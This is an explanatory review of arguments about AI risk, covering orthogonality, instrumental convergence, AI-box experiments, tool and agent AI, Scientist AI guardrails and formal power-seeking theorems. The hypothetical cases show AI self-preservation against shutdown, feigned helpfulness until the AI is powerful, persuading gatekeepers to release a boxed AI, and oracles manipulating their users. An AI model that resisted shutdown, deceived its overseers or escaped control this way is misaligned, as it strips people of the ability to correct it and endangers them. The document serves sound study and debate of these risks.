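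The first premise is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom made it easier to defend by using "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man might still be excellent at planning. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

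Much of this was already on the Extropians list. In 1998, Hanson wrote that intelligence hardly changes anyone's primary purposes, and Bostrom told Yudkowsky that he saw no level of intelligence at which wickedness becomes impossible. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom also suggests predicting an uploaded mind's motives from those of the person it came from, which parallels Hanson's idea of legacy.

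Bostrom's 1997 post on autopotent minds contains an early example of the second premise. His physics-solving AI had a reason to protect its goal, and the same reason would apply to an AI with almost any other goal. Finney gave a more general reason for optimism about prediction, using the example of a butterfly that avoids large animals without understanding them. Similarly, people may foresee that a superintelligence will want energy and will not want to be switched off, even if they can't follow its plans.

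The premise that few goals protect people goes back to Yudkowsky's reply to Reeves. It doesn't mean that most goals oppose people. A goal about chess, paperclips or decimals leaves people out, and an AI with that goal will look after them only as far as they are useful to it.

Den Otter relied on the last premise when he said that anyone living alongside a Power would be at its mercy. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the first superintelligence might well have no rival, and could then kill other agents, persuade them or block whatever they tried. The words "powerful enough" make the premise close to true by definition, so the open question is whether any AI will become that powerful. Finney's doubts about bottlenecks and physical handicaps bear on that question, and a reader who shares them can still accept the rest of the argument.

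None of this supports the strong reading. The word "few" in the third premise allows for some AIs that would have the same reasons to survive and gather resources, but would use them to help people. Such an AI would also want to keep its goal. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that a friend who tries to become somebody who wants to hurt you was never your friend. He concluded that the safest course was to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect people from other dangers such as nanotechnological weapons. Omohundro's "unless" also allows for a safe design.

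### Counting the decimals of pi

Bostrom ended his 2012 paper with an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. He didn't spell out its plan, but the steps are easy to infer.

Suppose the AI runs in a data centre that uses 100 megawatts. It could calculate more digits with more processors, so it would try to get them and the power to run them. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, 1.7 billion times what the data centre uses. If the number of digits rises in proportion to energy, an AI that captured all this sunlight would calculate 1.7 billion times as many digits a year. To do so, it would have to cover the fields and oceans with solar panels, blocking the sunlight that nearly all human food depends on.

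People would try to stop the AI. They could switch it off or change its goal to something more useful, and either would mean fewer digits. Bostrom notes that humans might threaten such an agent and are certainly physical resources. The AI therefore has a reason to disable people before it starts building.

The AI must also consider the risk of failing. Suppose people would destroy it if an attempt failed, leaving it with no digits. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of success, the attempt would yield on average 1,700 times as many digits as carrying on peacefully. But an AI that can plan would wait for better odds. If it expects its chance of success to rise from 1% now to 90% in ten years, it loses ten years of extra digits by waiting but becomes ninety times as likely to succeed. It would spend those ten years being helpful, because helpful AIs get more processors. Yudkowsky and colleagues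 also warned in 2010 that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they became powerful.

The plan depends on the AI caring only about digits. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an AI able to build collectors in space could leave the whole planet alone and lose almost nothing. If it cared about people even slightly, it might well leave them the Earth. Bostrom had this in mind in 1998 when he said that a superintelligence could be generous while giving up very little. However, the AI would have to start on Earth, where people could still interfere with it, so caring about them only slightly might not be enough to protect them in the early stages.

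Bostrom argued that an AI told to make 32 paperclips might not stop at 32, so a limited goal may not be the easy remedy it appears to be. After making the paperclips, the AI could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specification. If it is 99% sure when it finishes, and each inspection removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, its confidence rises to 99.9%, then 99.99%, and so on. Each inspection is worth doing if it has no downside and the AI has nothing better to do.

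If every inspection carried a penalty equal to 0.05 percentage points of confidence, the AI would stop after two, because a third would gain it only 0.009 points. An AI that needed only 99% confidence would not inspect the paperclips at all. Such limits make an AI safer than the paperclip example suggests, but somebody has to build them in, and the penalty has to cover the harms people care about as well as the cost of electricity.

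### The Giant Cheesecake Fallacy

Yudkowsky also warned against a bad argument for his own conclusion. In a 2006 draft of the book chapter that Hibbard had criticised, he imagined somebody who reasons that cleverer minds can make larger cheesecakes, that a superintelligence could make one the size of a city, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. This person never asks whether the superintelligence wants to make any. The chapter came out as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008).

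The Giant Cheesecake Fallacy is the mistake of concluding that an AI will do something because it can. Yudkowsky's examples included the argument that nobody should build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity. He thought it just as wrong to argue that people should build AI because it could develop medicines that save millions of lives. In both cases, the speaker assumes, without saying so, that the AI would decide to do what it could. Den Otter's case against Powers comes close to this mistake if anyone takes it to support more than the weak reading.

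The same fallacy appears in a common argument for the strong reading, that nobody can make an AI safe because it could rewrite its own code to remove any constraint. Yudkowsky answered that an AI's ability to change its motives does not give it a motive to do so. He said he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he did not want people to die.

The argument from indifference avoids the fallacy because its middle premises supply the missing motive. But people can still commit the fallacy when they reason about particular actions. Showing that control of the power grid would be useful to an AI does not show that the AI will seize it, because seizing it may take a lot of resources or be risky, and there may be an easier way to get electricity. Bostrom includes his exceptions for this reason.

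Yudkowsky's further reservation was that dividing a mind into capability and motive, though useful, treats it as more human than it may be. He preferred to ask where a system steers the future. When a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive there. This approach helps with systems that have no separate part anyone could label a goal. The example also shows how much the prediction depends on knowing the destination, since someone who knows only that the driver is skilful can't say where the car will end up.

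In a commentary published in 2012 with a reprint of *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen thought the fallacy applied to both utopian and dystopian predictions. He complained that Yudkowsky jumped straight to a superhuman AI without describing how engineers would get there. Allen thought the dangers might differ between an AI that reasons explicitly and one that works by less visible processes, or between one developed from self-driving cars and one developed from military robots. This is a fair criticism of the third premise in particular, because we can learn little about which goals a given kind of engineering will produce by counting goals in the abstract.

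### Whether "intelligence" has two meanings

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out their version of the case. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon hold that the first premise concerns general intelligence, which covers every ability that matters in people, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach whatever goal one has. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

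Ethical reasoning is an ability that matters in people, so a superintelligence should be better at it than anyone. Müller and Cannon consider a superintelligent AI that wants to win at Go. According to people who warn about AI, it might work out that it could bribe its opponent with stolen money, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI clever enough to think of all this would never realise that killing everyone is bad or that it ought to reflect on its goal.

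They suggest four possible answers: the AI cannot reflect on its goals, it can but would not, it would reflect but never revise them, or it would revise them but not act on the result. Häggström rules out an AI that cannot reflect, because a superintelligence by definition can do what people can. He also rules out one that revises its goal without acting on it, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts towards. He leaves open how often an AI would reflect, and expects it to revise its goal only in unusual situations.

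He gives the familiar reason that an AI judges any new goal by its present one, so a paperclip maker would usually refuse to switch to preserving ecosystems. It might switch for the sake of the paperclips if a stronger AI threatened to destroy them all unless it did, and offered to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips in return.

Häggström rightly answers the charge of ambiguity by concluding that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. To escape human control, an AI would need to plan, persuade, deceive and build things, all of which are ways of achieving its goals. If somebody insists that an AI without moral insight is not truly superintelligent, the argument can be made about a very competent agent instead.

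He is less convincing when he says that the Go player would reject the claim that killing everyone has negative utility because, for that AI, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. People who call killing bad do not mean that it loses games of Go. His better answer is that the AI could correctly conclude that killing everyone would reduce the world's pleasure or break the Ten Commandments, and still not care.

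Richard Loosemore of Wells College goes further than Müller and Cannon. He calls such doomsday scenarios logically incoherent, and expects an AI of this kind to notice the contradiction in its design and make itself safe. But an AI that wants only to win at Go has no contradiction to notice. Its goal conflicts with what its builders hoped for, and it would try to resolve that conflict only if it cared about their hopes.

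Häggström concedes that his defence would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and would then have to act on. He calls this view, which Yudkowsky held in the 1990s, the Moral Realism Tall Order. Häggström admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a stable paperclip goal is possible, which the Tall Order denies. He doubts that the Tall Order is true but thinks it deserves some probability. If it had a 30% chance of being true, and the risk were 10% if it were false, the overall risk would fall to 7% at best.

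In 2014, Bostrom considered what would happen if morality truly required maximising pleasure. A superintelligence that obeyed it would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient at producing pleasure, so everyone would die. Bostrom suggested that if people could choose the AI's values, they might let it have almost the whole accessible universe and keep the Milky Way for themselves.

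### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible. A car of any colour can have any engine, but most new cars are white, black or grey because those are the colours manufacturers make and customers buy. Similarly, a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips may be possible even if hardly any real project would produce one. Bostrom acknowledged this limit, and noted that even people who knew how to build a superintelligence might find it hard to give it a particular goal.

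To argue that indifference was likely, he therefore also needed to claim that simple goals are probably easier to build than human values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal themselves, because "calculate pi" takes one line and nobody has managed to write down everything people care about. It is less clear for an AI that learns from human writing or approval. Such an AI may learn something close to human values or something that only resembles them during training, and the thesis is compatible with either.

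There may also be fewer stable goals than the orthogonality thesis suggests. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of treating an AI's goal as something that may move as the AI reflects and improves. If orthogonality is right, the goal can settle almost anywhere, whereas the Moral Realism Tall Order allows only one stable goal. There might instead be a handful, each attracting the goals that start near it. Builders would then have to find out which stable goals are good for people and start the AI close enough to one of them. They could not choose any goal they liked, but they would have some room for error.

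A sceptic concedes little by accepting only that a powerful AI could be dangerous, as the economist Bryan Caplan's (2016) reply to Yudkowsky shows. Yudkowsky had asked him which steps of the argument he denied, beginning with orthogonality. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of that step too full of jargon to be sure about. Cars are not automatically safe either, yet most journeys end safely because manufacturers test cars and fix the faults they find. To show that powerful AI is dangerous by default, Yudkowsky has to show that builders who take only this ordinary care would usually fail. His best reason is that an indifferent AI might pass every test until it was too powerful for anyone to correct.

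## The view that capability can be built without aims or kept contained

An indifferent AI threatens people only if it can reach the things they depend on and has a goal that gives it a reason to take them. To get the benefits of a very capable AI without the danger, some writers have tried to remove the first condition by sealing the AI off from the world. Others have tried to remove the second by designing systems that have no goals of their own and only supply information.

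### An AI that only answers questions

The simplest sealed AI is a computer with no network connection or robot arms. Its programmers type questions and read its answers, and it communicates with nobody else. Writers on AI call such a system an oracle and the barriers around it an AI box. Like the locksmith in prison, an oracle would have great capability and very little power.

An oracle could still be useful, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If somebody asks for the factors of 8,051 and gets 83 and 97, they can multiply the two numbers and don't have to trust the oracle. But somebody has to take a new drug before anyone knows whether it is safe, and people can't fully test an economic plan without trying it. The oracle can affect the world through people who act on its answers, even if it never leaves the box.

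Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, lists problems with oracles that Bostrom had described in 2014. For example, an oracle that aims to answer as many questions correctly as possible might manipulate its users into asking easy ones. It might also try to simplify or control the world to make it easier to predict. These problems arise because such an oracle still has an aim, so containing it means containing an agent that may benefit from escaping.

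### The AI-box experiments

Vinge argued in 1993 that nobody could confine a superhuman mind. People who disagreed often told Yudkowsky that they would refuse to let the AI out, whatever it said. In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing that claim with a role-play, and he published the rules and the details of the first two games.

Yudkowsky played the AI, and the other person played a gatekeeper who alone could release it. They talked in a private text channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid a small sum. Both players agreed to reveal nothing except the outcome.

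Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did so in July for $20. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played the AI in three more games, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. The AI got out in the first of these but not in the next two, and he then stopped.

After the second game, he wrote more detailed rules. The person playing the AI could not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper had to release the AI deliberately, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words did not count. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, but had to keep talking until the minimum time was up.

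Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Gatekeepers released the AI in three of the five games, but five games are too few to estimate reliably how often gatekeepers give in. The games were also not a random sample, because Yudkowsky chose his opponents and decided when to stop. Even if they had been, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 15% to 95%.

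The games are better evidence against the claim that nobody who has firmly decided to refuse could be persuaded. Russell and McFadzean had each found it hard to imagine any words that would make them release the AI, but both released it, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about everybody. If a person could persuade them in an evening, a superintelligence probably could too.

Because the conversations are secret, nobody else can tell whether the gatekeepers would have released a real AI or were only willing to lose a game. Finney suggested letting others question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that readers could see how committed he was.

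The two losses show that some people can hold out against one man for a few hours. A real gatekeeper might have to hold out for years. If a gatekeeper has a 99% chance of resisting each day, and the days are independent, the chance of resisting for a year is 0.99^365, or about 3%.

In other ways, the game was easier for the AI than a real box would be. One person decided alone whether to let the AI out and had to accept whatever test results the AI player reported. A laboratory could require several people to agree. Yudkowsky suggested trying the game with a committee of gatekeepers but said he did not have time to run it.

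The rules also did not count it as a loss if the gatekeeper accepted a blueprint for a nanotechnological device, though a real AI could use such a device to escape. A real box might therefore fail even if nobody decided to open it.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky proposed an AI that he thought would not need to be contained. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) assessed the Singularity Institute for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded, and judged its plan for a Friendly AI very dangerous. In a part of the critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he imagined that 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the institute's apparently airtight argument that its AI would be Friendly. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure, but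 he distrusted any complex plan that people could not test before staking everything on it.

Karnofsky thought tools would be safer, and his main example in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* is Google Maps. It scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well.

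Karnofsky expected the tool not to seek power because neither of its steps is to make the quantity P as large as possible in the world. It works out what would raise P, reports this and stops. It would gain nothing by deceiving the user or preventing people from switching it off. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that such a program wants anything.

A tool with general intelligence could still do a lot. Karnofsky thought it might help people design a Friendly AI so effectively that earlier work on the problem would no longer matter. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why. It could even help improve itself, as long as the process ended after a set number of rounds and produced another tool.

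Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft. According to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser thought the part about tools was mistaken but conceded that the institute had not written a clear argument against it.

### A useful plan needs a search

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that both of the tool's steps were harder than they sounded. Even Google Maps does not check every route, and a general planner could not check every action, so it would have to search selectively. On hard problems, that search would itself take a lot of intelligence.

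His example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns will do, yet researchers took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20 moves or fewer. They had to study the puzzle's structure and write new programs to exploit it. To do better than people at such problems, a tool would also have to do original research and write its own code.

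This shows that a very capable tool would be much more complicated than a route-finder and harder for people to understand, but not that it would act on the world. A chess program can search billions of positions without doing anything outside the game. The search would become dangerous if it began to choose its own steps for their effects outside the computer, for example to get more processors. This is harder to rule out in a program that writes and runs other programs.

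Displaying the answer is also difficult. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. No user could read it, so the program needs some way to choose a summary. If it chooses the summary that leads to the best outcome, it may give the user false information that produces the right action. If it chooses the summary that makes the user's beliefs most accurate, it may make a prediction that comes true only because people believe it. For example, a forecast that a sound bank will run out of cash may frighten its customers into withdrawing their money.

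Karnofsky could avoid this by using a fixed display that does not depend on how the user is likely to react, but users would then understand less of a complicated plan. A plan can also be harmful even if the tool reports it honestly. Someone who asked for a plan to produce the most decimals of pi would probably reject one that covered the oceans with solar panels, but might miss an equally deadly step in a plan too long to check. A tool may have no motive to deceive its users, but they still have to describe what they want correctly.

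Yudkowsky accepted that a planner of this kind might be the best solution, but he argued that building it safely would take much the same skills as building a Friendly AI.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool because most software he knew could run that way. Yudkowsky replied that people mainly notice the software that interacts with them. A computer reallocates its memory and a car applies stability control without waiting for the user's approval. People usually let software act on its own when getting their approval would be too slow or add little.

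Branwen argued on economic grounds that keeping a human in the process becomes more expensive as AI improves, because the human takes up more of the total time. If a program takes a millisecond to choose a trade and then waits one second for a person's approval, each decision takes 1,001 milliseconds. Making the program infinitely fast would reduce this by only 0.1%, but removing the person would make trading about 1,000 times faster.

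People may also become worse at checking. In advanced chess, where players use programs during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, decided more and more games. Players now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

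Branwen's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because intelligence involves many choices. A system learns faster if it can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each and which experiments to run. He also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can restrict itself to answering questions, so it can match any tool, and it may do better when acting would help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

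Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks because he counts choices inside the computer as actions. Attention, for example, lets a neural network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. It has greatly improved AI, but Karnofsky's tool could use it without affecting anything outside the computer. Experiments in the world are more of a problem for a tool. It can recommend them, but if people have to approve each one, it may learn much more slowly than an agent that runs its own.

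Even if tools were as intelligent as agents, turning one into an agent would be easy. A programmer could replace Karnofsky's instruction to display action A with one to carry it out, then feed the results back in and repeat. Whether the new agent was dangerous would depend on what P left out and how much the program could access.

Readers of Karnofsky's second objection also made this point. One thought people would inevitably build agents because they always build what they can. Another replied that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built a cobalt bomb. He conceded that such weapons require massive infrastructure and political will, whereas once computers are powerful enough, building an agent may require only knowing how.

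Karnofsky had expected some people to build agents in a race for power. He argued that anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of Friendliness, so the remedy was security measures. Such measures may work against a few reckless programmers, but Branwen was mostly describing ordinary users who remove a human check because it is slow and costly. Stopping them would mean restricting what many businesses want to do.

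### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a way to get general capability without a single general agent. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) summarises the idea.

In this model, a highly automated research and development pipeline trains new AI systems, each of which provides a particular service. One might predict protein structures, another might help people write software, and another might drive a car. Together, the services could do a very wide range of work, and the pipeline could create more when people needed them.

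The pipeline is general and fairly autonomous, but it is at least one step removed from the world. The services deal with the world, but each has a limited job and little autonomy. A system that only predicts protein structures would have no reason to seek money or avoid being switched off. No single system would need both a broad understanding of the world and a long-term goal in it.

The pipeline is one weak point, and Matteucci and colleagues accept that it comes closer to having the properties that worry them than its products do. Another is that customers may combine the services. A company could connect a forecasting service to others that plan, write software and send payments, then run them all in a loop. The combined system would be an agent, even if none of the services was one.

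### Scientist AI

A more recent proposal is to train an AI in a way meant to keep it from having goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls such a system Scientist AI because it would try to explain the world rather than change it. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a pioneer of deep learning.

Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would produce theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Bengio and colleagues use no equations, but the standard Bayesian form of the idea is

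P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

where the sum is over all the theories. The system doesn't pick one theory and ignore the rest. It gives each one weight according to how probable the data make it.

This matters most when Scientist AI acts as a guardrail, checking another AI's proposed actions. Suppose an agent wants to change the controls of a power grid. One theory of the grid has a 90% chance of being right and puts the chance of a serious failure at 0.1%. The other has a 10% chance of being right and puts it at 20%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If people had set the limit at 1%, the guardrail would block the change, while a system that relied only on the likelier theory would allow it.

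Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to help people do research, including research on how to build even smarter AI safely. They argue that it could design good experiments without being an agent, by using its probabilities to work out which would be most informative. This partly answers Branwen, though someone would still have to run the experiments.

They expect Scientist AI not to seek power, because its training would favor accurate explanations regardless of what happened in the world after it gave them. Present methods often train an AI to get rewards or to imitate people, who have goals and sometimes deceive others. Scientist AI could also make its predictions for an imaginary world in which it did not exist or had no influence. If it predicted a bank run, for example, it would then have no reason to frighten the bank's customers to make the forecast come true. But such a forecast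 may be wrong about the real world, where people will read it and react.

Their boldest claim is that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power. The training would have one best solution, giving the correct probabilities, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. But the guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited computing power, which no real system would have. A real system's probabilities might still be badly wrong in unusual situations, where a guardrail would matter most.

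Bengio and colleagues admit that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, following its advice and telling it what happened. They propose to prevent this with technical guardrails, security and regulation, so the design alone does not remove the danger.

Unlike Karnofsky's human reviewer, the guardrail is software, so it may be able to check actions almost as fast as an agent proposes them. This would weaken Branwen's economic argument, because companies could keep the check without waiting for a person.

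### Which properties make a system dangerous

Tool AI, Drexler's services and Scientist AI all assume that capability alone does not make a system dangerous. Matteucci and colleagues develop this idea by describing a cluster of linked characteristics that they call "Property X". It includes

- instrumental rationality, which means choosing the actions most likely to achieve a goal
- agentic planning, the ability to work out a chain of actions that leads to a goal
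- strategic awareness, an understanding of who has power and how to influence what happens.

They think these properties are intrinsically dangerous, and that a highly capable system with a great deal of Property X is very hard to control. They compare capability to the amount of electricity a country generates, and Property X to the resulting carbon emissions. A country can generate plenty of electricity safely if it uses low-carbon sources.

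They also rated several systems to illustrate the idea:

| System | What it does | Property X |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Predicts the structures of proteins | None or low |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Drives a car | None or low |
| A simulated nematode worm | Evolves in a restricted artificial environment | Low |
| ChatGPT | Answers questions and writes text | Low to medium |
| Cicero | Plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | Medium |
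| Gato | Performs many different kinds of task | High |

The researchers rate a simulated worm higher on Property X than AlphaFold, which is far more useful, so capability and Property X don't always go together. But these ratings are their own judgements, and they admit that there is no agreed way to measure the property. Gato's rating is debatable because Gato learned mainly by imitating recorded examples.

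Matteucci and colleagues do think that capability tends to bring some Property X with it. A more capable system is likely to have a fuller model of the world, including cause and effect. This may make it more strategically aware, which can strengthen any tendency to seek power. If the system gains power, it becomes more capable, and the process may repeat. Designers may therefore have to keep choosing to leave out agency as their systems improve.

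AI without these properties would also be less useful for some tasks. Matteucci and colleagues think people could still use it to discover drugs, design fusion reactors and monitor public health. They expect the biggest losses in long-term strategic planning, military operations in hostile environments and autonomous scientific discovery. Governments and companies have strong reasons to hand some of these jobs over to AI.

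### Capability and access

Even an AI with all these properties needs some way to affect the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that capability becomes power only when people give a system access. They think people would expect an AI to prove reliable in less critical work before trusting it with important decisions.

This is a good reason to doubt that a clever program would take over the world soon after it was switched on. It is less reassuring about an AI that, like the one calculating pi, would be helpful until it had more power. Access may also give an AI more power than people intend. Bengio and colleagues point out that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely, so an AI with only an internet connection could do a lot. It might also gain access nobody meant to grant, by hacking computers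 or persuading people.

Competition makes it harder to be careful about how much access an AI gets. A company that gives an AI its email and bank account may get more work out of it than a cautious rival does. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports limits on access, but somebody still has to enforce them.

### What developers have built

By late 2026, leading developers were mostly building agents. They connected a language model to tools such as a web browser and a program for running code, often gave it network access, and let it work through many steps without a person approving each one.

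Matteucci and colleagues said in 2023 that ChatGPT had no agency, though it could discuss almost any subject. One reader replied to the forum post *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* that both sides had been fairly wrong. The reader said AI had become much more general than supporters of the tool view had expected but was still extremely non-agentic, and was surprised that it could do so much without agency.

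ChatGPT is good evidence that an AI can be broadly capable without being much of an agent. But Branwen noted that GPT-3, an earlier language model, could imitate agents convincingly even though its developers had trained it only to predict text. Developers later turned language models into agents by giving them tools and running them in a loop, much as critics of tool AI had predicted.

The change supports Branwen's economic argument better than his argument about intelligence. Developers built agents partly because customers wanted systems that could finish a job, a reason that would hold even if tools were just as intelligent. They also made models more capable by training them with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, which is some evidence that agency helps a system learn. But we don't know how capable a system without this training would be if developers had put as much money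 and computing power into it.

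## Whether most goals lead to seeking power

Developers now mostly build agents, so it matters whether having a goal is enough to make a capable agent dangerous. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that survival and resources help with most goals. Later researchers tried to prove something similar mathematically, but several philosophers have questioned how much the proofs show.

### The formal result

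Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Some critics had said that people fear power-seeking machines only because they imagine machines to be like humans. Turner and colleagues asked whether a tendency to seek power could come instead from the structure of an agent's situation.

They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has

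- a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in
- a finite set of actions
- a rule T(s, a), which gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes action a in state s
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

A reward function R gives each state s a number R(s), and represents the agent's goal. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects a total of

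R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

If γ is 0.5, a reward two steps away counts for a quarter of its full value. If γ is close to 1, the same reward counts for almost all of its value. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy gives the highest expected total. V*(s) is that total for an agent starting in state s.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they work out how well an agent starting there could do with one goal, then with another, and take the average. In symbols, this is

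POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E means the average over possible reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction turns the total into an average reward per step, so the measure stays finite even for a very patient agent.

### A fork with four outcomes

Suppose an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, people switch it off. If it goes right, it enters a hall where it can choose one of three final outcomes, such as running a farm, a library or a shipyard. Every final outcome, including being switched off, lasts forever. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so let the reward for each state be an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

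The left branch has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets one random reward there, which averages 1/2. In the hall the agent can pick the best of three random rewards, and the best of them averages 3/4, so going right seeks power in Turner's sense.

A patient agent cares only about where it ends up. Each of the four final outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right, so the agent goes right three times in four. The same is true if the rewards are drawn independently from any one continuous distribution.

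A less patient agent also gives weight to the reward from its one step in the hall. With these rewards, its chance of going right is 1/2 + γ/4. If γ is 0, it looks only one step ahead and is equally likely to go either way.

Turner and colleagues rearranged a reward function's rewards among the states so that their result would not depend on one distribution. Four different rewards can go to the four final outcomes in 24 ways, and the largest reward is on the right in 18 of them.

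Their proof pairs these arrangements. If being switched off has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the farm's makes the farm best. Every arrangement that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, so at least as many favour the right as the left.

This pairing guarantees only half. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) used several swaps at once to raise the guarantee to three-quarters in a small example from the earlier paper. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

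### What the theorem requires

The version of the theorem that applies to the fork has four main conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- The agent maximises its average reward over the long run, as if γ were 1.
- The larger set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Neither set may share states with the other long-run outcomes that could be best for some goal.

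Another version holds for any γ, but it also requires the steps along the way to match. The fork doesn't meet this requirement because only the right branch has a hall. Turner and colleagues admit that such symmetries are hard to satisfy.

If an environment represents being switched off as a state that the agent can never leave, then shutdown is just one possible long-run outcome. When the agent can reach several others, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most ways of assigning rewards. Turner and colleagues conjecture from this that very patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. But they say they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek power in their sense take it from anyone else.

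They also note that real tasks usually hide some information and that trained policies are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli addressed part of this by extending the result to "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those whose choices people can redirect by changing their goals. The agent does not have to be competent. At the fork, an agent that picked one of the four outcomes at random would go right three times in four, and so would one that always sought its worst outcome. The result is therefore robust, but it comes from counting outcomes and shows little about what intelligence adds.

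### Whether power is worth its price

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that such a superintelligence would have three tendencies, but doubts that they include seeking power or resources.

Gallow first distinguishes Bostrom's claim that power would be useful to an agent that had it from his claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue power. Only the second lets us predict what an agent will do. A billion dollars might help Gallow with many of his aims, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much of his time and he might well fail.

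Gallow assigns each possible world a random degree of desirability. If the agent then makes a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. If there are more than two, it is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. Suppose an act gives each world W a probability P(W). If the desires are normally distributed, the act's expected value varies from one set of desires to another in proportion to

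√(sum of P(W)²)

Suppose an agent's goals are picked at random, so that the value it places on each possible world varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The expected value of an act with a certain outcome then also has a standard deviation of 1, while that of an act that spreads its chances evenly over four worlds has a standard deviation of 0.5. The certain act is more often very good or very bad by the agent's standards, so it is more likely to be the best of several options. But Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources leaves less to chance.

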